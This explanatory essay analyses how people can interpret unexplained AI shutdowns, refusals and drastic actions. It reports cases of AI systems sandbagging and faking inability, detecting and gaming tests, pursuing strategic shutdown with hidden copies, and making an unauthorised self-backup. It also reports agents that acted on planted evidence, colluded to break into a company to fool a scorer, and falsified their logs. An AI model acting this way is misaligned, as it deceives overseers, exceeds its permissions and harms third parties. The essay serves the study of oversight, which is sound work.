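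They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

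Officials could choose judges from different developers, or older models with different weaknesses. But the AIs best able to follow a superintelligence's reasons for closing the laboratories would be those closest to it in ability, and some might be copies of it. They would probably share its mistakes, and if it was misaligned, they might also share its goals.

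## Unexplained withdrawal and refusal

An AI that shuts itself down or refuses a request usually leaves investigators less to examine than one that closes laboratories. They have to list the possible explanations and look for evidence that would be likely if one were true and unlikely if any of the others were.

### Two silent machines in fiction

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined both refusal and withdrawal in *Golem XIV*, part of his book *Imaginary Magnitude*. In the story, the American military spends a fortune on computers to plan its wars. One of them, Golem XIV, announces that it has no interest in American supremacy, and won't change its position even when threatened with dismantling. A more powerful machine, Honest Annie, cuts itself off after nine months of education and stops answering questions. The authorities suspect its builders of sabotage.

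In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, the supercomputer Honest Annie stops talking but apparently keeps working. In the afterword, a scientist who knew Golem says terrorists tried to blow up both machines. The brakes on their truck jammed, a radio transmitter broke down, two of the plotters fell ill, and an explosion killed four. The scientist believes, without proof, that Honest Annie caused these accidents, much as a person might swat a fly. A machine that no longer answers may still be pursuing its goals, so observers first have to establish whether it has stopped acting.

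Golem lectures to scientists at MIT until one night it too falls silent. The electricity meters show that its consumption and Honest Annie's both rose at 2:10 a.m. and later dropped to zero. Golem drew 90% of its permitted power for nine minutes, and by one calculation Honest Annie used the same amount. The scientists conclude that this was neither an accident nor a defect.

Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive. If each machine had a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given night, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing that night would be one in a million. But a single cause, such as a fault in the grid, could have stopped both. Honest Annie also normally generated her own power, so a zero reading on the grid's meter wouldn't prove that she had stopped.

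A month later, experts examine the machines and find a worn contact and traces of radioactivity. Most of them think the machines damaged themselves deliberately so that nobody could revive them. The press calls it suicide, but the scientist rejects this because Golem maintained its own temperature and air supply and could have died at any time by neglecting them. Others say its mind had decayed, and cite its last lecture, which many found incoherent. It may also have left on an invisible cosmic journey, or come to harm while trying to raise its own intelligence.

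The terrorists suspect that Golem staged its death so that they would discuss it by telephone and give themselves away. Months of further silence don't refute this theory, because a patient enough machine would stay silent that long.

The scientist thinks that Golem's last lecture was a farewell in which it explained why it was leaving, and that its listeners failed to understand because they didn't want to. He admits that his evidence is circumstantial and that he relies on a feel for Golem's character that he can't put into words. A description on lem.pl, the official Lem website, still calls the departure "inexplicable".

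### Four explanations for a shutdown

When an AI running a power system stops without saying why, its operators have at least four explanations to consider. The AI may have malfunctioned. It may have met a shutdown condition that its makers built in. It may have judged that continuing to run would cause harm, for instance because intruders were about to seize it. Or it may have stopped as part of a strategy.

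A built-in condition could be as simple as a rule that the AI must stop if its sensors disagree. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose something more radical, an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its makers would get work out of it by putting obstacles in its way, such as keeping the shutdown button in a safe that the AI might reach only after completing enough tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off instead of using its new ability against people, so the goal works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

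Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutting itself down is a safer goal for an AI than most. An AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep gathering resources to check its count or make spares. An AI that wants to shut down can't do anything more once it has succeeded. It is also unlikely to think it has shut down when it hasn't, since, as Descartes pointed out, anything that is thinking can be sure that it exists.

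If the makers built the power-system AI this way, its shutdown would be a success by both their standard and the AI's. It could also be a warning that the AI had gained an ability its makers feared. Operators who mistook the shutdown for a breakdown, repaired the machine and removed the safe might put a dangerous AI back in charge of the grid.

Problems with the proposal would make such a halt harder to interpret. An AI might learn to value pressing the button rather than being shut down, and disable the button so that it could keep pressing it. Nate Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that an AI that wants to be shut down will manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI meant to draw cute animals that draws disturbing ones so that its users turn it off. They reply that its makers could learn from such failures and change the AI's incentives,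 but accept that this might be impossible with a superintelligence. Strange alarms in the weeks before the power system stopped might have been the AI's attempts to get the operators to switch it off.

A strategic shutdown is harder to understand because halting usually defeats an AI's goal. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, points out that even an AI that only has to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off. But halting can serve the goal if a similar successor will pursue it, as in Bostrom's example. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 10% chance of reaching its goal while suspicious operators watch it, and that a successor they trusted would have a 30% chance. If it cares only about the goal, it should shut down so the successor can replace it.

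The AI could also leave a hidden copy of itself to carry on its work. Yudkowsky says a safe shutdown would have to rule this out. If the AI wanted to stop only temporarily, it might set up defences to keep anyone from permanently disabling it while it was off, as Goldstein and Robinson note. Investigators could look for hidden copies and for such defences.

### What an orderly handover shows

Suppose the AI spent its last twenty minutes charging the reserve batteries, reducing the load on the busiest lines and returning each substation to manual control, but still gave no reasons. For each explanation, the operators estimate how probable it was beforehand and how probable such an orderly handover would be if it were true. They multiply these two numbers, then divide each product by the sum of the products, 0.54.

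| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of an orderly handover | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Built-in shutdown condition | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Judgement that it did harm by running | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Strategy | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The handover made malfunction the least probable explanation instead of the most probable, but it hardly helps the operators tell a well-meaning AI from a scheming one. Before the handover, it was twice as probable that the AI had judged that it did harm as that it was acting strategically, and the ratio is now 2.25. The ratio barely changed because either kind of AI could have a reason to hand over well. An AI that cared about the public would want to keep the lights on, and an AI that hoped for a similar successor would want the operators to remember it fondly.

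The result also depends on how much time the AI had. If intruders were only minutes away, a well-meaning AI might have had to stop at once. Suppose it would manage an orderly handover only half the time, while a strategic AI, which could choose its moment, would manage one 80% of the time. After an orderly handover, the AI would then be only 1.25 times as likely to have stopped because it judged that it was doing harm as to have stopped for strategic reasons. After an abrupt halt, the first explanation would be five times as likely as the second.

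The makers can help by checking whether they built in a shutdown condition. If they didn't, and the other numbers in the table stay the same, the chances become 13% for a malfunction, 60% for a judgement that it did harm, and 27% for strategy. But the makers' records show only what they intended, and an AI can learn a goal in training that nobody meant to give it.

Searching for a hidden copy would help less, partly because an AI that expects its makers to build the successor doesn't need to hide anything. Suppose half of all strategic AIs would leave a copy, and investigators would find it 40% of the time. They would then find nothing in 80% of strategic shutdowns, so an unsuccessful search would raise the odds against strategy only from 2.25:1 to about 2.8:1.

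Signs that the AI had deliberately made itself impossible to restart, like the damage in Lem's story, would be evidence against a malfunction, but they would also leave its motive unclear. A shutdown-seeking AI might want to stay off permanently, a well-meaning one might want to keep intruders from restarting it, and a strategic one might want the operators to order a replacement.

Even if the operators became certain that the AI had stopped to protect the grid from intruders, those intruders might have been engineers running a security test.

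### Running saved copies

The operators may have a saved copy of the AI from before the shutdown. They could run copies of it through the same decision hundreds of times in a simulated control room, using the data recorded that night and changing one thing at a time.

Suppose the recorded data contain signs of intruders, and any built-in condition involves a shutdown button behind an electronic lock. The operators try three changes. They remove the signs of intruders, convince the copy that any successor will have very different goals, or fit a much stronger lock. An AI that wanted only to stop running the grid, or to get itself replaced, wouldn't need the button, because it could hand over control and go idle. The table shows what a copy that believes the simulation is real should do under each explanation.

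| Explanation | No sign of intruders | Successor with different goals | Stronger lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | Keeps running | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| Software fault | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Built-in shutdown condition | Stops | Stops | Keeps running |
| Judgement that intruders would make it do harm | Keeps running | Stops | Stops |
| Strategy | Stops | Keeps running | Stops |

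Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If copies stopped in 97 of 100 runs with signs of intruders and in 2 of 100 without them, the operators would have good evidence that those signs had caused the shutdown, but they still wouldn't know whether the intruders were real.

The copy must also have the information the original had. A copy saved a week before the shutdown lacks whatever the AI learned in that week. If the warning that prompted the shutdown came through an unrecorded channel, every copy would keep running and the operators would wrongly blame the hardware.

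The tests weaken further if the copies recognise them, as current models often do with ordinary evaluations. A strategic copy could then imitate a well-meaning one by stopping when it saw signs of intruders, running when it saw none, and ignoring the news about its successor.

Suppose a well-meaning AI would show this innocent pattern 90% of the time, and a strategic AI that didn't recognise the test would show it 5% of the time. Seeing the pattern would then multiply the odds against strategy by 18, from 2.25 to 1 to about 40 to 1. Now suppose the strategic AI recognises the test 90% of the time, and then shows the pattern as often as a well-meaning AI would. It would show the pattern in about 82% of tests overall, and the odds would rise only to about 2.5 to 1. But if a copy kept running after learning that its successor would have different goals, that would still be strong evidence of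 strategy, because a well-meaning AI would have little reason to do so.

If the operators gave a copy of the AI exactly the same inputs as the original, down to the random numbers it used, the copy could not tell the simulation from the real night. If its software and hardware also worked the same way, it would do exactly what the original did, so this test could reveal little more than a hardware fault. To learn about the AI's motive, the operators have to change something, and a superintelligence might notice that the altered evidence didn't fit together.

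### Four readings of a refusal

Refusals are easier to investigate than shutdowns in one respect, because the AI is still running and people can ask it for other things. When the AI declines to design the vaccine, the health ministry has four readings to consider:

- It cannot design the vaccine, perhaps because it lacks data about the virus.
- It may not, because its makers have forbidden this kind of work.
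- It will not, for a good reason, such as the government's plan to release the virus abroad.
- It will not, for a bad reason, such as wanting the epidemic to spread.

The example assumes that the AI could easily design the vaccine, but the ministry wouldn't know that.

If the AI's makers have forbidden it to help, its refusal is what they intended, even if patients die because of it. The ministry can then ask the makers to justify their rule, without depending on the AI for an explanation. If the AI is allowed to help but chooses not to, it may be the only one that knows why.

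### Telling inability from sandbagging

An AI that is unwilling to do a task can pretend to be unable to do it. For example, it could give a health ministry a vaccine that doesn't work and claim that this was its best attempt. Researchers have looked for ways to distinguish this behavior, called sandbagging, from real inability.

One method comes from psychologists who examine people suspected of faking an impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score about as well as someone who guesses. Anyone who scores much worse must know the right answers and be avoiding them. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets 25 right on average and has about a one in 7,000 chance of getting ten or fewer.

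When researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour certain positions in the list of options rather than avoid the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one model, Llama-3-8B, chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. If the right answers are spread evenly over the positions, a model that always picks E will score the same as one that guesses at random, so its score will look like real inability. The pattern of its answers may still reveal a policy.

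Some models may favour certain answer positions even when they are trying to answer correctly, so investigators would need to compare the pattern with the model's normal answers. A superintelligence could avoid producing such a pattern by picking its answers at random.

A series of tests may reveal more. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) considers an AI that is tested repeatedly until the series ends or the AI appears too dangerous to continue. It proposes using the sequence of scores to tell sandbagging from incompetence, which would help investigators who have no access to the AI's network. For example, if the evaluators stop any AI that scores above 70, scores that rise quickly to 68 and then hover just below 70 look suspicious, because an incompetent AI has no reason to level off there. But if the AI doesn't know the limit, or levels off well below it, the scores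 will be less revealing.

Investigators with access to the network can try to bring out the hidden ability. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites 2024 work in which Tice and colleagues recovered such abilities by injecting noise into the network. Random changes normally make a network worse at a task, but in a sandbagging network they may disrupt whatever is suppressing the ability.

To test methods like this, researchers need models they know are underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used password-locked models, which researchers train to show their full ability only when a prompt contains a password. It warns that real sandbaggers may be harder to expose, because they might adapt to attempts to draw out their abilities. They also might not think of themselves as underperforming, in which case even an honest account of their reasoning wouldn't mention it.

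The same study notes that in real audits it would also be hard to tell whether a model is sandbagging or doing badly because nobody has found the right way to ask it. No number of failures would therefore prove that the AI lacks the skill the ministry needs, but one working vaccine against a similar virus would show that it probably has it.

### Declining openly without giving reasons

An AI can withhold its reasons without hiding the fact that it is refusing. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, lets the company's model Claude decline all or part of a task without explaining why, if Claude thinks that prudent. But Claude should make clear that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". It should not deliberately give a worse answer while implying that this is the best it can do.

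According to the document, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. If someone's life is at risk, it should at least refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information. A ministry that gets an open refusal can turn to other scientists the same day, whereas it may lose months testing a useless design if it gets that instead.

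The constitution also covers a request much like the ministry's. It says Claude shouldn't produce content that would give real help to people who want to make biological weapons, even if the person asking is probably doing legitimate work such as vaccine research. The risk of helping an attacker by mistake is too high. If Claude refused an honest ministry on these grounds, it would be doing what its makers intended, and the refusal would not be evidence that the ministry had done anything wrong.

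Businesses that build products on Claude can also restrict what it does, so a refusal may come from a company's instructions rather than Claude's own judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the published policy describes, so the policy doesn't prove why Claude refused in a particular case.

Anthropic had already let some models go beyond refusing requests. Its *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) announced that the two models could end a chat if a user persisted with harmful requests or abuse. They were to do so only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation had failed, or if the user asked them to, and not if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

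The company introduced this mainly in case the models have welfare that such conversations could harm, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they do. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks and what looked like distress when users sought harmful content. It also tended to end harmful conversations in simulations that gave it the option. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a reporter's attempt to trigger the feature, during which the model kept talking. This is consistent with the feature being a last resort, though one attempt doesn't show how often the models use it.

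When Claude ends a chat without explaining why, a user can compare the ending with the conditions Anthropic published. If Claude closed a chat about a cake recipe, something would clearly have gone wrong. Users can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, which is a small version of the experiment with saved copies. If the chat ends whenever a certain request is included and continues whenever it is left out, the request is probably the trigger. The user still won't know whether the model is acting on something like distress or on a habit from its training.

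### Separating the readings of the vaccine case

The ministry could first ask the makers whether any rule or instruction forbids the work. If one does, the makers could lift it for a test on a harmless virus. An AI that was only following the rule should then comply. The ministry could also ask the AI for a cattle virus vaccine that takes the same skills to make. If the AI succeeded, the ministry could largely rule out a lack of skill, and would only have to check that the AI had enough data on the new virus.

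The ministry would then have to judge whether the AI's reason was good or bad. An open refusal is some evidence of a good reason, because an AI that wanted the epidemic to spread might do better to supply a useless vaccine and waste the ministry's time. Suppose the ministry thinks good and bad reasons are equally probable, and that an AI would refuse openly 90% of the time if its reason were good and 20% of the time if it were bad. An open refusal would then raise the probability of a good reason from 50% to 82%.

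This evidence is much weaker if nobody else could design a vaccine in time. A hostile AI would then gain almost as much from refusing openly as from supplying a useless vaccine, and it wouldn't risk being caught cheating. If a hostile AI would refuse openly 70% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of a good reason only to 56%.

The ministry could learn more by changing who would receive the vaccine design. An AI that refused because the government planned to release the virus might agree to give the design to an international health body, or to every country at once. But if it feared that the design would show people how to alter the virus, it would refuse everyone, just as a hostile AI might.

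To tell those two possibilities apart, the ministry could ask for help that doesn't reveal the design, such as a treatment, a diagnostic test or a quarantine plan. An AI that wanted to protect people would have reason to provide whatever it could safely share. A hostile one might refuse, or help only in ways too minor to slow the epidemic. The ministry should therefore ask for something that would save many lives and that doctors could check, such as a treatment they could compare with existing care in a trial. If the AI supplied one that clearly worked, it would be hard to argue that it had refused the vaccine to let the epidemic spread.

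## Unexplained drastic action and rules set in advance

If a superintelligence refuses a request, a ministry can make another and learn from the reply. After a drastic action, the harm may already be under way, so people may have to respond before they can judge the action. AI systems have taken drastic actions in tests and, in July 2026, against a real company.

### Bold action on planted evidence

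In May 2025, Anthropic published a technical report on its model Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model managed information for an invented drug company. After a simulated user asked it a simple, loosely related question, it found documents suggesting that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial from the regulator. Before the user could step in, it emailed a summary to American health regulators, copying the financial regulator and the news organisation ProPublica. In other tests, it locked users out of computer systems.

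The drug company test included an instruction to act boldly and follow conscience over routine procedure. Subtler instructions led to similar but somewhat less extreme behaviour. Anthropic searched 414 transcripts of automated tests for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. It found 58 cases for Claude Opus 4, compared with 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4.

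The model gave its reasons in the email, which included the number of adverse events, cited an internal memo and named the day executives would destroy the data. The email could have saved patients' lives if all this was true, but if the documents were misleading, the model would have accused innocent people of a crime in front of a journalist. Anthropic called such interventions "perhaps appropriate in principle", but warned that they could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

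The testers had made up the information in these tests. In another test, they let the model discover evidence that its successor would work only for Wagner, a Russian mercenary group. Anthropic says this evidence was barely plausible, yet the model made an unauthorised backup of itself and left a note saying that it was preventing harm. Someone who planted similar documents in a real company's files might provoke the same kind of action.

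Even without forgeries, an AI that acts on suspicion could often be wrong. For example, it might read the files of 10,000 companies, ten of which are hiding a fraud. If it recognises nine of the frauds and mistakes 1% of the innocent files for fraud, it will send nine justified reports and about 100 unjustified ones. All of them could be equally detailed and sincere. Regulators could at least check a report before acting on it, whereas locking people out of a system does harm immediately.

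### How investigators inferred a motive

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, gave no public explanation, so investigators had to infer their motive from records. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which had been running the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

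OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises, which an automated scorer would mark. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

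METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping their peers. Many had several motives, but the primary one was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30.

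The agents were also mistaken about what they needed. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained illegitimately. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. They had also found no general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period METR studied. The attack therefore failed by both the agents' standard and their makers', and it harmed Hugging Face. Someone who knew only about the break-in could not have worked out that it was pointless.

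METR presents its answers as preliminary. It had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, although the cases METR found were all small experiments. The transcripts were so long that AI analysts had to read most of them. These analysts made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers, and METR couldn't rule out that they had lied. An AI analyst also sorted the motives of the 100 agents, and nobody had time to check its work carefully.

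OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing it removed was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* still called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American crash investigators get. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry would also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training had caused their behaviour. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

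The investigators learned as much as they did because the agents' reasoning was candid. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued anyway, because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR isn't sure why the agents put a lot of work into falsifying the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning.

### When to stop an act nobody understands

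When laboratories across a country are closed, officials can't wait months for an inquiry. What they should do in the meantime depends on how likely each kind of mistake is and how much harm it would do.

Let p be the probability that the act is good. Let B be the cost of letting a bad act stand, and G the cost of stopping a good one. If the officials let the act stand, their expected cost is (1 − p) × B. If they stop it, their expected cost is p × G. They should therefore stop it if

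(1 − p) × B > p × G

which is the same as

p < B / (B + G)

If letting a bad act stand does 20 times as much harm as stopping a good one, the threshold is a 20/21, or about 95%, chance that the act is good. The officials should therefore stop even an act they think is 90% likely to be good. Out of 100 such acts, 90 would be good and 10 bad. Stopping them all would do 90 units of harm, and letting them all stand would do 200.

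The threshold is lower when the stakes are more even, as in the earlier example where it was 55%.

Officials who start with even odds need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of more than 19 to pass the 95% threshold, and few of the sources discussed so far come close. The inspectors' confirmation of a leaking freezer had a ratio of 18, but it was evidence of a leak rather than of a good closure. The threshold also prevents moral paralysis, because officials can decide without knowing whether the act was good.

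### Irreversibility and resistance

Stopping an act can be impossible to undo, even when it looks like the cautious choice. Suppose that if the AI was right, reopening the laboratories would release a pathogen that kills 1,000 people. If it was wrong, each week of closure kills ten patients because hospitals can't identify their infections. The officials can reopen the laboratories and switch the AI off now, or leave both as they are for a while. The table gives the threshold for three situations.

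| If the officials leave the closure in place | Expected deaths if it is bad | Deaths from ending it if it is good | End it if the chance it is good is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one week | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| For ten years | 5,200 | 1,000 | 84% |
| For one week, with a 10% chance that a hostile AI becomes unstoppable and kills a million people | 100,010 | 1,000 | 99% |

Without the danger in the last row, the officials should usually wait a week, because they can reopen the laboratories later but can't recall a pathogen. Waiting makes sense only if they expect to learn something during the week. If they keep postponing the decision without learning anything, they will end up with a ten-year closure that they wouldn't have approved at the start.

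The possibility of a treacherous turn can outweigh everything else. If there is a 10% chance that a hostile AI will use the week to become unstoppable, the officials should act at once unless they are almost certain that the closure is good. Even if the chance is only 0.1%, they should act unless they are at least about 50% sure that it is good. Nobody could reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 10% chance, so two officials who agreed about everything else could reach opposite decisions.

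The AI might also defeat an attempt to stop it. Let s be the probability that the attempt works, and K the cost of making it, such as the damage the AI would do while defending itself. The officials should try if

s × (1 − p) × B > s × p × G + K

If B = 20, G = 1 and K = 2, and the attempt is certain to work, the officials should make it whenever p is below 86%. If it has a 50% chance of working, they should make it only when p is below 76%. If it has a 10% chance, they should never make it, even if they are sure the act is bad.

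Officials who expect an AI to become more powerful have a reason to stop it early, but once it is powerful, they may have a reason not to try. An AI that wanted to be left alone could also exaggerate how much damage it would do if anyone tried to stop it. It is therefore better to decide who can stop the AI, and on what grounds, while people still have the power to enforce the decision.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

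Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, made an early proposal for what people should tell a superintelligence to do. He imagines that Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew this would see that giving Fred box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what a person would want with better information, and says that Fred's volition is to have box B.

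The AI would extend this idea to everyone. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had matured together, then act on the wishes these improved versions shared. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that almost everyone might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, while disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

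The improved versions might want things that make no sense to people today. Yudkowsky's example is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify preventing them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The AI should need much more certainty to act on an incomprehensible "do this" than on an incomprehensible "stop". By the time he finished the essay, he doubted that this rule belonged in the AI's initial design, and thought of it as one that people might adopt later.

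On this principle, an AI's unexplained refusal would need less justification than an unexplained change to people's lives. Closing every laboratory is hard to classify, since it prevents a possible leak but also forces a country's doctors to treat patients without diagnoses.

Coherent extrapolated volition would give a meaning to "good for those it affects", but the officials couldn't use it to check the AI. The AI could claim that citizens would want the laboratories closed if they knew more, but only the AI could do the calculation needed to test that claim. Conitzer satirizes a similar problem with a council of counterfactual ant preferences. Arbital recommends coherent extrapolated volition only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a very complicated goal, and advises against trying it with their first advanced AI.

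### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky also considered letting someone check the result before the AI put it into effect. This person, whom he called the Last Judge, would be unusually tolerant and broad-minded. The judge would look at the predicted outcome and give a single answer, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop.

A judge who could correct the AI's plan could impose personal preferences on everyone. In a thought experiment on Arbital, ancient Greeks build such an AI and look at the future it has planned. They are horrified that it lacks glorious deaths in battle, and are tempted to override it. But if they refuse on principle to look, they might miss a fault that turns their world into paperclips. One suggestion there is that a single volunteer look at the outcome in a room full of explosives, which go off if the volunteer rejects it. The programmers would then learn only that the answer was no.

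Under this arrangement, the judge looks only at the outcome and so wouldn't need the AI's reasons, but would depend on the AI's prediction being honest and complete. An AI that could fake a video of a diamond in a vault could presumably also fake a prediction.

An accurate picture would also be hard to judge. Yudkowsky thinks any future, however good, is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies us. He points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. A judge with a similar reaction would veto some good futures. Suppose the judge vetoes 80% of bad futures and 40% of good ones. Developers who were 90% confident in their AI would still be 82% confident after a veto, and might suspect the judge was wrong. Yudkowsky left open whether a Last Judge would be necessary.

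Thomas Cederborg criticises this kind of safeguard in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*. He mostly considers a judge made by extrapolating a real person into a wiser mind, to which the designers give an off switch for the AI. He argues that people would still urgently need to work out which goals are safe to give an AI, because the switch could fail. It might be faulty, or reckless people who were sure they had found the right goal might remove it. Sensible people might also disable it if it kept vetoing their AI and they thought it was malfunctioning, especially if they feared a rival was about to launch something worse.

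Cederborg thinks even a switch that worked perfectly might not protect anyone. In his main example, the designers extrapolate a man called Steve, but they have misunderstood what a human mind is. The resulting mind realises that it didn't come from a real human, and this makes it so uncomfortable about overruling humans that it approves whatever they have planned, including a terrible future. Steve doesn't object because he doesn't understand the problem. The AI doesn't object either, because the designers' procedure defines its goal and there is no objectively correct way to extrapolate a person.

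A judge could make things worse by giving developers a false sense of security. Cederborg compares these developers to a driver who would be safer without a seatbelt because he thinks it prevents all injuries. He doesn't oppose having a judge as long as developers don't rely on it.

The example of Steve isn't an objection to the ordinary human judge Yudkowsky had in mind. But an ordinary human might understand very little of a superintelligence's plans. Extrapolating the judge would improve their understanding, but the extrapolated judge might no longer care about the people they are supposed to protect.

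Cederborg also found a flaw in a related proposal, Bostrom's method for combining people's conflicting wishes. It has people negotiate knowing that if they fail to agree, any of them could be randomly chosen as dictator. A small group that sincerely wanted to torture everyone else could therefore demand enormous concessions. Yudkowsky agreed in a note added to Arbital's page in 2023. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to carry out his own proposal.

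### Counting unexplained irreversible acts as failures

A simpler rule would avoid the need to define everyone's good. An AI's makers could announce that they will count any unexplained irreversible act as a failure, whatever its results, and respond by taking away the AI's control. This would settle one of the three standards of success in advance, because the makers can't have intended an act they had forbidden. The officials could then remove the AI's control of the door locks without first deciding whether closing the laboratories had been good for the country.

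The rule would also make silence stronger evidence of misalignment. In the earlier calculation, aligned AIs stayed silent 40% of the time and misaligned ones 50%, so silence lowered people's confidence that an AI was aligned only from 90% to 88%. An aligned AI that knew the rule would explain itself whenever it could, or choose a milder act. If aligned AIs then stayed silent only 2% of the time, and misaligned ones still 50%, silence would lower people's confidence from 90% to about 26%.

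A misaligned AI could satisfy a rule that requires only an explanation by inventing a story, so the makers should require an explanation that someone can check. Claude Opus 4 would have satisfied the weaker rule, since it gave its reasons in detail while acting on false evidence.

It would also help if the AI had to explain itself before acting, and to wait long enough for someone to object. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent posted a risky proposal on the message board and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. None did, and it went ahead. Another agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when a peer vetoed this as manipulation. In the drug company case, the people able to object might have been the ones committing the fraud, so an AI should be able to explain itself to an independent body instead.

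The rule would condemn some acts that are good for people. An AI might act without explaining because a pathogen is minutes from escaping, or because an announcement would warn someone who is about to release it. The rule could still save lives overall. Suppose that an AI would carry out 100 unexplained irreversible acts, of which 80 would save 100 lives each and 20 would cause 1,000 deaths each. A rule that prevented all 100 acts would save 12,000 lives on balance, but 8,000 people would die whom the AI would have saved.

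This is the same calculation as the stopping threshold, applied to a whole class of acts. With these losses, the rule is worth having unless more than about 91% of unexplained irreversible acts would be good. The rule should lower the share that are good, because aligned AIs would begin to explain most of their good acts. The acts still unexplained would include the bad ones and those taken in the few real emergencies when explaining was impossible.

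Makers could allow for some of those emergencies by accepting an explanation shortly after the action, in confidence if necessary. Courts do something similar when they excuse a hiker who broke into a cabin to survive a blizzard. An AI that acted for a reason it could never reveal or couldn't put into words would still break the rule. An aligned AI might do this if it decided that the lives it could save were worth losing its position, so breaking the rule is strong evidence of misalignment but not proof.

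The makers would also have to define "irreversible". Officials can reopen a laboratory in minutes, but patients may have died while it was closed. An AI could also close one laboratory a day, and each closure would look minor and easy to reverse, so the rule would need to limit the total harm an AI could do without explaining itself.

### Whether power needs public reasons

So far, the case for demanding explanations has been that they lead to better decisions. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives another reason in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). He argues that good results are not enough to justify power over people. The powerful must also use proper procedures and have the right to be in charge. Those who govern people through computer systems, he says, owe explanations to the democratic community as a whole, so that citizens can determine whether that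 power is justified.

Lazar is writing about people who use computers to exercise power, but his argument extends to an AI that exercises power itself. On this view, the closure could wrong citizens even if it prevented an epidemic and everyone later agreed that it had. The AI would still have taken control of the country's laboratories without letting anyone challenge its decision or find out what limits it recognised. Citizens would have been lucky, like the subjects of a kind dictator, and would have no assurance about the AI's next decision.

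Consequentialists, who judge acts entirely by their consequences, can reply that explanations are valuable because they expose mistakes and discourage abuse. If an explanation would let a pathogen escape, insisting on it means letting people die for the sake of a procedure. Most citizens of democracies also accept that their governments shouldn't publish the names of their spies.

The comparison with spy agencies justifies the AI's silence less than it seems to. Citizens can know which laws permit an agency's secrecy, and judges or members of parliament can often examine what it has done. No law permits a superintelligence to withhold its reasons, and nobody can examine them on the public's behalf. Consequentialists could also support a strict rule that the AI must explain itself, since people can't reliably identify the rare cases in which silence would do more good.

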